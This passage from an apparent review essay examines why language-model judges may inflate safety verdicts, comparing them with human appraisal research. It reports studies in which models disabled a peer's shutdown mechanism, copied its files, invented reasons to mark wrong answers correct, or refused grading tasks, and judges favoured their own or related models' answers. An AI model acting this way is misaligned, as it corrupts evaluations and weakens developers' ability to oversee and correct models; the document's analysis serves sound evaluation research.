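On HarmBench, all three judges became more lenient towards ambiguous answers under all three statements. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 did. Qwen2.5-72B marked as many ambiguous answers unsafe as before, or slightly more, and DeepSeek-R1 became stricter with all four types of answer under the deployment prompt.

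For the ambiguous answers, the average fall of 3.6 points is about 0.07 standard deviations. This is close to the laboratory result in Jawahar and Williams's meta-analysis (also about 0.07 before their correction) and far below the field result. The comparison is rough because it sets yes-or-no verdicts against scale ratings, but it suggests that the students' ratings were a fair guide to how language-model judges behave.

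Gupta and colleagues base their main statistical argument on a count of cells, where a cell is one judge's results for one type of answer from one collection under one stakes statement. HarmBench and WildGuard together give 72 cells. They count 58 that moved towards leniency and calculate that chance would produce a count that high less than once in a thousand times. But the 58 include cells that did not change. In the appendix, 46 cells became more lenient, 10 stayed the same and 16 became stricter.

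A split of 46 to 16 would be very unlikely by chance if the cells were independent, but they aren't, because each neutral result is the baseline for three cells. For example, DeepSeek-V3 marked one of the 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe under the neutral prompt and none under each of the other three prompts, so a single verdict produced three "lenient" cells.

Grouping the cells that share a baseline leaves 24 comparisons. Judgements became more lenient on balance in 17 of them, became stricter in 5 and did not change in 2. A split at least this lenient would occur by chance slightly less than 1% of the time. Even these comparisons are not fully independent, because all three judges read the same answers. Leniency is still a better explanation than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

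Individual cells may also have moved by chance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that running an unchanged judge a second time altered 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Those judges were choosing between two answers, and safety verdicts may be steadier. But if a rerun changed even a tenth of the verdicts in a group of 150 answers, the share marked unsafe would typically move by 2.6 points, and most of the 72 cells moved by less than 3. Two of Gupta and colleagues' judges ran at a setting that removes most of this randomness, but DeepSeek-R1, which produced the 9.8-point drop, did not, and a drop picked out for its size is likely to be partly luck.

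Choosing a different judge may well matter more than adding a stakes statement. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, changing the judge moved the overall score by up to four points.

A fall in unsafe verdicts is not always inflation. Refusals and harmless answers are safe, so a judge that flags fewer of them has become more accurate. The experiment shows that verdicts changed, but it does not show whether those on the ambiguous answers became less accurate, because the paper reports no human labels for them. A careful person might well call the answer about household chemicals safe.

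### What else the added text could have changed

None of the four prompts was a placebo. All three stakes statements open with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and give the evaluation's purpose before any consequence. A placebo would have the same opening and about the same length but no stakes, such as a note that staff will file the results by date. Without one, any change in the verdicts could have come from the consequence, the mention of a safety programme or the extra text, as with Lukassen and colleagues' notes about an answer's author.

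The MT-Bench results suggest that the added text may have changed how judges interpreted the task. Under the neutral prompt, the judges marked between 55% and 77% of refusals to answer ordinary questions "unsafe". A refusal to help with writing or arithmetic is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, so the judges may have been applying the label to bad answers in general. Adding a stakes statement lowered the share of ambiguous MT-Bench answers that DeepSeek-V3 marked unsafe by 6 to 13 percentage points, but raised the share of refusals it marked unsafe by 4 to 11 points. If the judge had only become more lenient, both shares should have fallen.

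The effect also didn't grow with the stakes. Gupta and colleagues expected the shutdown prompt to produce the most leniency, because shutdown is permanent. Averaged over the two safety collections, unsafe verdicts fell by 2.2 points under the retraining prompt, 1.3 under the shutdown prompt and 1.2 under the deployment prompt. If the judges had been trying to protect the rated model, the threat of shutdown should have made them more lenient than the threat of retraining, which the prompt describes as a way to improve the model.

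Most of the leniency under the deployment prompt, Gupta and colleagues' main reason for suspecting a trained disposition, comes from one judge. Under that prompt, unsafe verdicts fell by 2.4 points for DeepSeek-V3, 0.9 for Qwen2.5-72B and only 0.3 for DeepSeek-R1, whose leniency on HarmBench and strictness on WildGuard almost cancelled out. A trained habit of avoiding conflict is still possible. But the effect was similar for threats and rewards, and no larger for the gravest threat, which is also what we would expect if the judges were responding to the added text itself.

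### Did the judge's reasoning really never mention the stakes?

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the consequences into account. They report no matches in 4,560 pieces of reasoning and conclude that monitoring a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias.

Zero matches is hard to believe, given the search terms. The list contains obvious terms such as "decommission" and "millions of users", but also "production", "consequence", "permanently" and "shut down". The judge was reasoning about requests for harmful help, including some about dangerous chemicals. Among thousands of such passages, at least one would probably mention the production of a drug, the consequences of an attack or an injury that harms someone permanently. The search should have returned these as false matches.

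The appendix accounts for 3,460 of DeepSeek-R1's verdicts under the three stakes statements, not 4,560. Even among these, if only one piece of reasoning in 500 contained any of the listed terms, the chance of finding no match would be about one in a thousand. A fault in the search seems more likely. For instance, the program may have received empty text, because some services return a model's reasoning separately from its answer. Anyone with the saved outputs could check this quickly by searching for "consequence" in the judge's reasoning under the neutral prompt.

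We don't yet know whether the judge mentioned the stakes. Even if it never did, that would be weaker evidence of hidden influence than it seems, because a model asked to assess an answer will mostly write about the answer, and its reasoning might leave out the system prompt whether or not that prompt affected the verdict.

The three judges also date from 2024 and early 2025, and Gupta and colleagues list the absence of leading commercial models as a limitation of the study. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. More recent models have faced a similar choice in a quite different kind of test, in which they knew more about the model they were grading.

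### Grading a model that will be shut down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* placed eight models in an imaginary company and gave them tasks that would lead to another model, the peer, being shut down. The abstract reports rates of protective behaviour of up to 99%, but this should not be read as a rate of inflated grades. According to Fortune, in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer it had worked well with. Some of the other high rates are for copying a peer's files to another server. A model judge that can only return a verdict cannot do either of these things.

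Two scenarios tested grading directly. In one, the model summarised a year of financial data for which the peer was responsible and graded the result from A to C under company guidelines. The data showed steady losses, so the correct grade was C, which meant the peer would be shut down. In the other, the model compared 20 of the peer's outputs with a benchmark. It had information that the company would retire the peer if its score fell below a threshold. The researchers had chosen outputs that deserved to fail. One version imitated a safety evaluation, using harmless material about the colour red in place of harmful content. Another scenario ran the same kind of grading task with and without monitoring.

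This design avoids one weakness of the stakes-statement experiment because each grading task had a correct result. The reported grading rates are also differences from a baseline, so ordinary mistakes don't count as protection. The abstract doesn't give these rates separately, so it shows that models distorted their work to protect a peer but not how often they inflated a grade.

In this study, some models did write about the stakes. The researchers asked them to reason in a scratchpad and told them nobody would monitor it. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would lift the peer's score above the shutdown threshold. This looks much more like what Longenecker's executives did than anything in the stakes-statement experiment, because the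 model had worked out that the answers were wrong and changed the score to get a particular result.

Claude Haiku 4.5 more often objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. A refusal doesn't inflate a grade, but it leaves a gap in the results, and a developer who drops such cases could lose those that deserved to fail. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, likewise found that when four models faced shutdown decisions, some overrode the decision, some refused on principle and some complied. How a judge responds to high stakes may therefore depend a good deal on which model it is.

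These models also knew much more about the peer than a safety judge normally would. A company file, a memory summary or the system prompt described how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Models protected good peers more than bad ones, but they protected even bad peers to some extent. Jawahar and Williams suggested a similar reason for the large purpose effect in field studies, where raters and ratees deal with each other over a long period. A judge that sees single answers from an unnamed chatbot has no such history with it.

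### Would the same models protect a person?

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the study, told Fortune when it appeared that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. The paper offers several possible explanations. The models may have been playing a role or imitating patterns in their training text. Safety training may have given them too broad an idea of harm. They may also have a genuine motive to preserve other models.

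A later replication tested five of the original models, with about 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. Most trends went in the same direction, but the rates were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team had also rerun Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got different results from those it had published. This may be because the provider changed the model, so a developer can't assume that a six-month-old test of a judge still applies.

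The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept the history of the working relationship the same. Across the four models tested, the human and the AI received similar protection, with no significant difference. To check that the models had understood the change, the replicators had a separate model read the graders' reports, and it identified the human employee as a person in at least 99.8% of cases. With about 50 runs in each condition, though, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen points.

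This result is evidence against the idea that models inflate grades out of a special loyalty to other AI systems. It is consistent with models having too broad an idea of harm, since losing a job and being shut down can both look like harm to the one being graded. It is also consistent with models imitating the many people in their training text who cover for a colleague, since a model that learned to do this would do it for whoever is in the colleague's position.

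The models' stronger protection of cooperative peers is some evidence that they are imitating people, who tend to cover for colleagues they get on with. Concern about harm alone would not explain the difference, because shutdown is just as final for an uncooperative peer. But a model might also judge that a helpful peer deserves shutdown less, and the replication did not test for this. An experiment could help separate the explanations by keeping the relationship the same and varying the consequence of a low score, from a written warning to dismissal. If concern about harm causes the inflation, it should increase as the consequence gets worse.

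More recent work suggests that loyalty to AI systems may still play some part. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five newer models acted as though they cared about the welfare of other models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern. For example, it supported a model that expressed distress, and its apparent concern increased with the distress. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for models of their own family than for others. Cassel and colleagues call this regard "apparent" because behaviour that looks considerate may have another cause. The examples they highlight involve helping other models and designing experiments on them, so it is still unclear whether the same partiality would raise a grade.

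## Fear of how the rated party will react

A low rating can also cause trouble for the supervisor who gives it. The employee may argue, sulk, file a grievance or stop being helpful, and the two still have to work together. Interviews such as Longenecker's could not show how strongly this fear affects a rating. Padgett (1988), in *Performance Appraisal in Context*, tried to measure it by collecting two ratings of the same employee from the same manager, the official one and a private one that nobody at work would see.

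### Two ratings of one employee

Padgett's 124 managers worked for one large university in the American Midwest, in units ranging from grounds maintenance to the health centre. She asked each manager about the employee they had evaluated most recently, so that nobody could choose a favourite. The managers filled in a questionnaire about that employee and about appraisal in their unit, then met her for an interview.

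After about half an hour of informal talk, meant to build trust, the manager rated the employee again on the employer's usual form, considering only how well the person did the job. Managers often seemed confused by this request until Padgett remarked that people sometimes consider other things in official evaluations. After that, most had no trouble, and many volunteered that their official ratings did not always reflect their true opinion. She asked for a copy of the official rating only after the manager had completed the new one. She removed three managers who thought the employee's work had changed since the official rating. Six others had dropped out, which left 115.

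The form had seven or nine headings, such as dependability and job knowledge, each with a five-point scale. Over 70% of the managers had given a higher official rating than their private one under at least one heading.

Some of this is probably noise. Few people rate someone identically twice, and with seven or nine headings there is a good chance at least one official rating will be the higher of the two. In 35% of the differences Padgett found, the official rating was the lower one. If managers' opinions drift up as often as down, drift could explain all of those and an equal number of the upward differences, leaving only about 30% of the differences as real inflation. That share would be larger if managers gave some of the low official ratings deliberately, as the executives in Longenecker's study said they sometimes did.

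Nearly 70% of the managers had not distorted the overall rating. Longenecker's executives, by contrast, had reported distorting the overall rating more than its parts, because pay and promotion depended on it. Padgett gives two possible reasons for the difference. First, ratings had little effect at this university, because a union contract set most people's pay, staff got promoted mainly by applying for another post, and managers hardly ever dismissed anyone. Second, managers had to attach a written explanation if they gave the top overall rating, "outstanding", but not if they gave that rating under a single heading. Many said they avoided the overall "outstanding" for that reason.

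Both reasons fit, and the study doesn't distinguish between them. But the second suggests that a little extra work can keep a rating down, even when the manager wants to please the employee.

### Which managers inflated

Padgett turned the upward differences into an inflation score for each manager and fitted a set of linked equations to the scores and the questionnaire answers. She had expected that managers who feared a hostile reaction would feel less free to be honest and would therefore inflate more. The link between fear and freedom to be honest was too weak to distinguish from chance, but managers who felt less free did inflate more. The coefficient was −0.29, meaning that managers one standard deviation higher on freedom to be honest were about 0.29 standard deviations lower on inflation, other things in the model being equal.

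She then used the software to find extra links that would improve the fit. One ran directly from the expected reaction to inflation, also with a coefficient of −0.29, meaning that managers who expected a constructive response inflated ratings less. This is the study's main evidence that fear of a reaction raises ratings. Padgett rightly says that it needs to be confirmed in another sample, because a search for better-fitting links will also pick up chance patterns in the data.

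The five-point scale may also explain part of the link's strength. A manager who privately thinks an employee deserves a 5 cannot inflate the rating and probably expects a pleasant conversation. One who thinks the employee deserves a 2 can inflate it by up to three points and has more reason to expect trouble. Inflation and expected trouble would then be correlated even if fear influenced no one. Padgett's model can't rule this out because it does not include the manager's private rating as a separate cause.

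Managers who could back up their ratings with specific examples of good and bad work felt freer to be honest (0.35). Multiplying this by the link from freedom to inflation gives an indirect effect of about −0.10, or −0.06 in the revised model, so documentation seems to reduce inflation slightly.

Padgett predicted that managers who wanted the employee to like them would feel less free to be honest, but they felt slightly freer. She explains this by saying that such managers feel more uncomfortable about appraisals, but that would produce a coefficient with the opposite sign. The scale may not have measured quite what its name suggests, which is a reason to trust experiments more.

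### Experiments on answering to the ratee

In an experiment, all raters can judge the same piece of work, so they have the same room on the scale to inflate. Klimoski and Inks (1990), in *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, told some raters that they would discuss the rating with their subordinate face to face, others that they would give written feedback, and others that they would not have to answer for the rating. Some raters also received a favourable or unfavourable self-appraisal from the subordinate. According to the summary in Fredholm (1998), *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, raters who expected to meet the subordinate gave significantly higher ratings than those who did not have to answer for them. The summary also reports that ratings followed the self-appraisal and were highest when it was favourable.

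Raters may soften their feedback to protect themselves as well as the person they are rating. In *Withholding negative feedback* (Jeffries and Hornsey, 2012), students assessed another student's essay and were told whether the writer had low, medium or high self-esteem. Their assessments were kindest when they expected to deliver them in person, less kind when the assessments would reach the writer anonymously, and harshest when they would not reach the writer at all. Anonymous raters don't have to face the writer's reaction, so the drop in kindness between the in-person and anonymous conditions suggests self-protection. The further drop when the writer would never see the assessment suggests some concern for the writer, although raters were no gentler with writers of low self-esteem.

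The pattern appeared only among raters with low self-esteem. BPS Research Digest's *Who are you protecting when you praise a dud performance?* (2012), which describes the same experiment with 263 students, reports that raters with high self-esteem gave the same kind of feedback in all three conditions. Fear of a reaction is therefore a poor explanation for inflation in general, since some people hardly seem to feel it.

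Kindness doesn't explain inflation well either. Clare (2011), in *Sender Trait Altruism and Deception in Feedback Situations*, cites a 1997 study by Waung and Highhouse in which people with more empathic concern were less likely to inflate. This agrees with Kusterer and Sliwka's finding that prosocial supervisors took more care. But Clare's own experiment, in which 121 students read a good or a bad résumé and gave spoken feedback to its supposed author, complicates this. Clare expected the more altruistic students to convey the résumé's quality more clearly, but the results did not support this and hinted at the reverse.

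Expecting a feedback meeting can also change what the rater thinks. In *An examination of the consequences of feedback requirements* (Facteau, 1995), 201 students watched a video of someone at work. Those who knew they would have to give that person feedback noticed more of the good moments, formed a better private opinion and gave a higher public rating. Expecting to give feedback had no further effect on the public rating once Facteau controlled for what the students noticed and privately thought. The students who expected to give feedback were also more anxious, but anxiety did not explain their higher ratings.

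Padgett's study counts only the gap between a manager's private and official ratings as inflation. If a manager has come to think better of a difficult employee because she dreads the review conversation, both ratings will be too high, and the gap between them won't include that inflation.

Raters are lenient mostly toward poor work. Fredholm describes an early experiment by Fisher in which raters who had to answer to the subordinate were more lenient when the work was poor, but not when it was good. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), raters of moderately poor clerical work were more lenient when they expected to give feedback or saw the subordinate's self-rating, and they gave the highest ratings when both applied. Self-appraisals affected the ratings of poor performers but not of good ones in *Accountability Forces in Performance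 Appraisal* (2002), an experiment with 261 students. In *Effects of Sex on Raters' Accountability* (2003), 130 student raters gave higher ratings after a high self-assessment than after a low one, whatever the sex of the rater or the ratee.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on accountability offers an explanation that doesn't need fear. As Fredholm describes it, people who must justify an opinion to someone whose views they know tend to adopt those views, because it saves effort. They think harder only when they don't know what the other person wants to hear. An employee's view of the right rating is rarely a mystery. In a meta-analysis that Fredholm cites, self-ratings were more than half a standard deviation above supervisors' ratings. A rater who answers to the employee therefore knows which answer will go down well, and it is a high one. (Answering to one's own boss may work differently,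 since the boss may want accuracy.)

Some inflation happens after the rating is decided, when the manager explains it to the employee. *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* reports six studies with 1,954 people in which managers gave negative feedback indirectly and overestimated how accurately employees understood it. An analysis that added 11 unpublished studies found a moderate effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The same problem could arise when a language-model judge writes a tactful critique for another model to act on, but not when it returns the word "unsafe" to a program.

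### What remains when the rater is a model

In the phishing example, the chatbot is never shown the judge's verdict and could not reply if it were. None of the situations supervisors fear can arise, so this part of appraisal research gives no reason to expect inflation.

But a language model can be agreeable without fearing anyone. Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and making the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Since people often like to hear that they are right, a model can learn to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

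Sycophancy resembles Tetlock's explanation more than it resembles fear. It requires someone to agree with and some sign of what that person wants. In ordinary grading, the judge's user is the developer's program, and the rated model is a third party. A sycophantic judge would therefore lean towards any preference the developer reveals in the judge prompt. If the prompt is neutral, the judge has little to agree with. Sycophancy would favour the rated model mainly in set-ups where that model can address the judge, which it can do in two ways.

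### A defence inside the answer

The rated model's output can include a justification of itself, which can reach the judge without any conversation between the two. For example, a chatbot might end a phishing email with a note that the message is a harmless training example that nobody could misuse. Such a note is equivalent to a self-appraisal.

The experiments on students suggest that such a note should make the judge miss more harmful answers but hardly change its verdicts on harmless ones. For a chatbot close to the pass mark, even a moderate increase in missed harmful answers could determine whether it passes.

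An agent's closing claim of success often swayed the model judges in *OSReward*, but favourable cues barely moved those that Xu and colleagues tested. The results probably differ because a claim has more influence when it is harder to check. It may be hard to tell from a long record of actions whether an agent really deleted a file, but it is usually easy to see whether an answer contains a usable phishing email. A safety judge for chatbots should therefore be less susceptible to such claims than a judge of agents.

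A developer could test this with answers that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. The developer would add the same reassuring note to all of them and compare the judge's verdicts with those on copies that carry an irrelevant note of equal length. If the reassuring note makes the judge more lenient only towards harmful answers, it has the same effect as the self-appraisals had on the students.

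### Appeals and rebuttals

The rated model can also object after the verdict if the set-up allows it, which is the closest equivalent to the meeting that supervisors dread. To tell whether the judge gives way too easily, we need to know how often it abandons correct verdicts. A count of all reversals would also include wrong verdicts that it ought to change.

Even a fairly good judge can produce a misleading failure rate this way. In a hypothetical case, 25 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, so it should fail a test that allows at most 2%. The judge correctly flags 20 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, so it reports a failure rate of 3.0% and the chatbot fails. If the chatbot can then contest every flag, and the judge withdraws 8 of the wrong flags and 5 of the correct ones, 17 flags remain. The reported rate falls to 1.7%, and the chatbot passes.

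| | Before appeal | After appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 20 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 10 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 88% |
| Reported failure rate (true rate 2.5%) | 3.0% | 1.7% |

The chatbot has no reason to contest a verdict of "safe", so nobody reopens the harmful answers that the judge missed. Similarly, few employees complain that their rating is too high. Someone who reviewed only the flagged answers would overlook the missed ones and conclude that the appeal had improved the judge.

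Allowing appeals only against "unsafe" verdicts would lower the failure rate even if the judge were not sycophantic. Judges are somewhat inconsistent, as the reruns in *Behind Aggregate Scores* showed, so some of these verdicts would change by chance on a second look. To measure sycophancy, an experimenter would have to compare three kinds of follow-up: a neutral request to check the verdict, an objection that gives reasons, and an objection that expresses only displeasure. The experimenter should also contest "safe" verdicts. Changing a verdict for good reasons is part of the judge's job, but a judge is sycophantic if it abandons correct verdicts of either kind more often after an expression of displeasure alone than after a neutral request.

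### Which evaluations have such a channel

Evaluations differ a good deal in how far they let the rated model address the judge, and the expected inflation differs accordingly.

| Set-up | Can the rated model address the judge? | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, one verdict | Only through the answer itself | None, unless the answer argues its own case |
| Grading over several turns | Yes, before the final verdict | Lenient if the judge states a provisional verdict and the model objects |
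| Appeal against a verdict | Yes, after an "unsafe" verdict | Lower failure rate, partly through legitimate corrections |
| Debate before a judge | Yes, but so can an opponent | Little on average, if both sides argue equally well |
| Agents reviewing each other | Yes, repeatedly | Largest, especially if each also rates the other |

In a debate, one model argues that an answer is safe, another argues that it is unsafe, and the judge decides between them. The judge cannot agree with both, so sycophancy does not obviously favor either side. This balance is lost if the rated model is much more persuasive than its opponent or always speaks last.

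Agents that review each other's work are the closest automated equivalent to colleagues in an office. If they keep a record of past exchanges, an agent that receives a harsh review can return one later, and a reviewer that depends on the other agent's help could lose it. The graders in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* were partly in this position because they had a history with the peer, but the peer could not retaliate, and the threatened shutdown gave them a different reason for leniency. A clean test would remove the shutdown and vary only whether the reviewed agent sees the review and can respond.

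The experiment by Klimoski and Inks would be easy to repeat on an ordinary judge. An experimenter would tell the judge in one prompt that it must explain its verdict to the rated model in the next turn, in a second that it must write a report to the rated model, and in a third, of the same length, that a program will store the verdict. If scores rise under the first prompt even though no conversation takes place, the judge has probably picked up the human habit from its training, and a developer could avoid it by leaving such announcements out of the prompt. If scores change only once the rated model actually replies, developers need to watch only the set-ups that allow a reply.

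## Judges that rate their own work or that of related models

Many employers ask staff to appraise their own work, and these self-ratings tend to be flattering. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, combined 128 samples in which employees and their supervisors rated the same work. In Western samples, self-ratings were on average 0.32 standard deviations higher than supervisors' ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average self-rating would be higher than about 63% of supervisors' ratings.

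Self-ratings and supervisors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 (0.34 after a correction for random error). People who rate themselves one standard deviation above the average self-rating are rated, on average, only about a fifth of a standard deviation above average by their supervisors. Two supervisors' ratings of the same people typically correlate at about 0.5. An employer couldn't correct self-ratings by subtracting 0.32 from each, because they also rank people differently than supervisors do.

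Comparing employees' self-ratings with their supervisors' ratings doesn't show who is right, since employees see all of their own work and supervisors see only part of it. But supervisors are often lenient themselves, so self-ratings may be inflated by more than the gap between the two.

*Self and Superior Assessment* (Fisher and Russ, 1986) describes a study in which 65% of lower-level supervisors put their own performance in the top categories, while their bosses put only 23% of them there. One cause is that people take credit for successes and blame failures on circumstances. An employee who carefully recalls everything she thinks she was responsible for will therefore recall mostly good work, while her boss holds her responsible for the failures too. Fisher and Russ think this habit protects people's self-esteem but may still be an "honest mistake", because people don't know they are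 doing it.

Self-ratings aren't always inflated. *Effects of the Purpose of the Appraisal and Expectation of Validation* (Farh and Werbel, 1985), a field experiment, found that leniency depended on the purpose of the ratings and on whether people expected them to be checked against independent measures. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* found no leniency under conditions that favoured accuracy. But low stakes alone may not prevent inflation. *Differences in self- and managerial-ratings on generic performance dimensions* (Van Lill and Van der Merwe, 2022) used 883 ratings collected in South Africa for development purposes only, and managers' ratings were still more conservative than self-ratings.

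A model that judges its own answers could overrate them by mistake, even though it has no pay raise to gain. The same gap in knowledge that led it to write a bad answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A judge that chooses its own answer over another model's may have written the better one. Likewise, a judge that prefers answers from its own family, meaning related models from one developer, may be choosing better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families make 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers, with no judge rating its own output. The Qwen judge appeared biased, giving its own family's answers 16 percentage points more support than other families' answers, while the Yi judge appeared fair, giving its own family no extra support.

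But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% of the available support, while the Qwen judge gave them 62.0%. Yi's answers received 42.1% from the other three judges and 49.7% from the Yi judge. Both judges therefore scored their own family's answers 7.6 points higher than the other judges did. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

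Guessing can also look like self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and if it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, and counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference. The judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that four earlier methods had measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

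The correction can even reverse which judges look biased. Roytburg and colleagues' results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on one set of everyday requests show this clearly:

| Size (billions of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 |
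| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The largest judge had the strongest real preference for its own answers, even though it made the fewest mistakes in its own favour. The smallest judge chose almost at random, which makes it seem the most biased.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a different design in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, giving 20 models pairs of answers that two other judges had scored almost equally. They also found that more capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more biased. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable judge will be more impartial about its own work.

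### Passing work that has failed

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges mark answers against written criteria, as a safety judge does. They chose criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed a criterion that its own output had failed, and divided that rate by the same rate for unrelated models' output. A judge that is equally lenient to both scores 1.

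In one study, judges could be over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output was their own. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. On the instruction-following criteria, eleven of the twelve judges scored above 1, meaning they favored their own output, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, six judges scored above 1.5, and GPT-5 scored 20.

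Whether a ratio of 1.5 changes the result of a safety evaluation depends on how often the judge misses unsafe answers. Suppose a judge misses 20% of unsafe answers from unrelated models and 30% of its own. If the chatbot in the phishing example has a true failure rate of 2.7%, an equally accurate but unrelated judge will report about 2.2%, and the chatbot will fail. If the chatbot judges itself, it will report about 1.9% and pass. A judge that misses 2% of unrelated models' unsafe answers and 3% of its own has the same ratio, but its bias would rarely change the result. GPT-5's ratio of 20 implies that it wrongly passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures, since it can't have passed more than 100% of its own.

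Strong models also tend to fail on hard problems, where mistakes are harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often all twelve judges marked it correctly. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and to zero in the easiest. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B fell from 6 to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is no clear bias. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, perhaps a large part for some judges.

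Grouping by difficulty cannot rule out that a judge approves its own wrong answers by honest mistake. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code for the wrong problem, and if it misreads the problem again as a judge, it will approve the code. Other judges may easily see the same error. This could be why the bias was so much larger on code than on simple instructions, which are harder to misunderstand.

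Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. A program can't check these criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large judges as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, the two largest increases were from Gemma-4B, which raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5, which raised its own by 4.6. Five of the twelve judges lowered their own scores, and the median judge raised its own by about half a point.

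They also found that judges favoured themselves much less when marking single answers than when choosing between two, so safety evaluations that mark answers one at a time may be less affected. On HealthBench, however, the bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, as safety criteria usually do.

### The same answers before different judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

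Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, out of a possible seven. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 positions) and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B (0.32), whose answers the panel ranked last. In simulated conversations with patients, the average bias was about half as large.

The eight models came in four pairs, each pair from one family. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than outsiders did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes each answer's own author, so it can't show by itself whether the related model shares the preference. But we can work that out from the two averages together. Let A be the author's bias compared with judges from other families, and R the related model's bias. Then:

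(A + R) / 2 = 1.27

A − R / 7 = 1.22

The second equation subtracts R / 7 because the related model is one of the seven other judges. The solution is A ≈ 1.4 and R ≈ 1.2, so a judge favoured the related model's answers almost as much as its own. A developer that avoids self-grading by using another of its own models as the judge may reduce this bias very little.

When judges rate the same set of answers, differences in answer quality can't explain why their rankings differ, but differences in the judges' taste still can. A developer may train all its models towards the same idea of a good medical answer, and a judge that shares this idea will rank its family's answers highly, and might be right to do so. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their review by doctors, so their results show that judges disagree in ways that favour their own families, but not which rankings are wrong.

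A judge can also favour its own answers in a ranking without inflating their scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. If answers must reach a pass mark, a harsh judge may therefore fail its own model despite strongly preferring it. Four of the eight models scored their own answers at least 0.3 points higher than the other judges did.

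### The same action in the judge's own turn

Some systems have a model check an action it has just taken, such as when a coding agent reviews its own changes before submitting them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the verdict, using ten models.

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other two conditions, it appeared in the judge's own turn, and the judge rated it either in the same turn or after a follow-up question. A judge has self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably when the action appears in its own turn than when the same action appears in the user's.

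In one test, Khullar and colleagues had models write patches (changes to a program) and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They ran the project's tests to find out which patches worked, and used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

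The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, where the judge ordered about 1 pair in 100 wrongly. When the patch was in the judge's own turn, the score was 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same turn, or about 8 and 11 wrongly ordered pairs in 100. Ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, just as students' ratings of poor work did when they had to answer to the person they rated.

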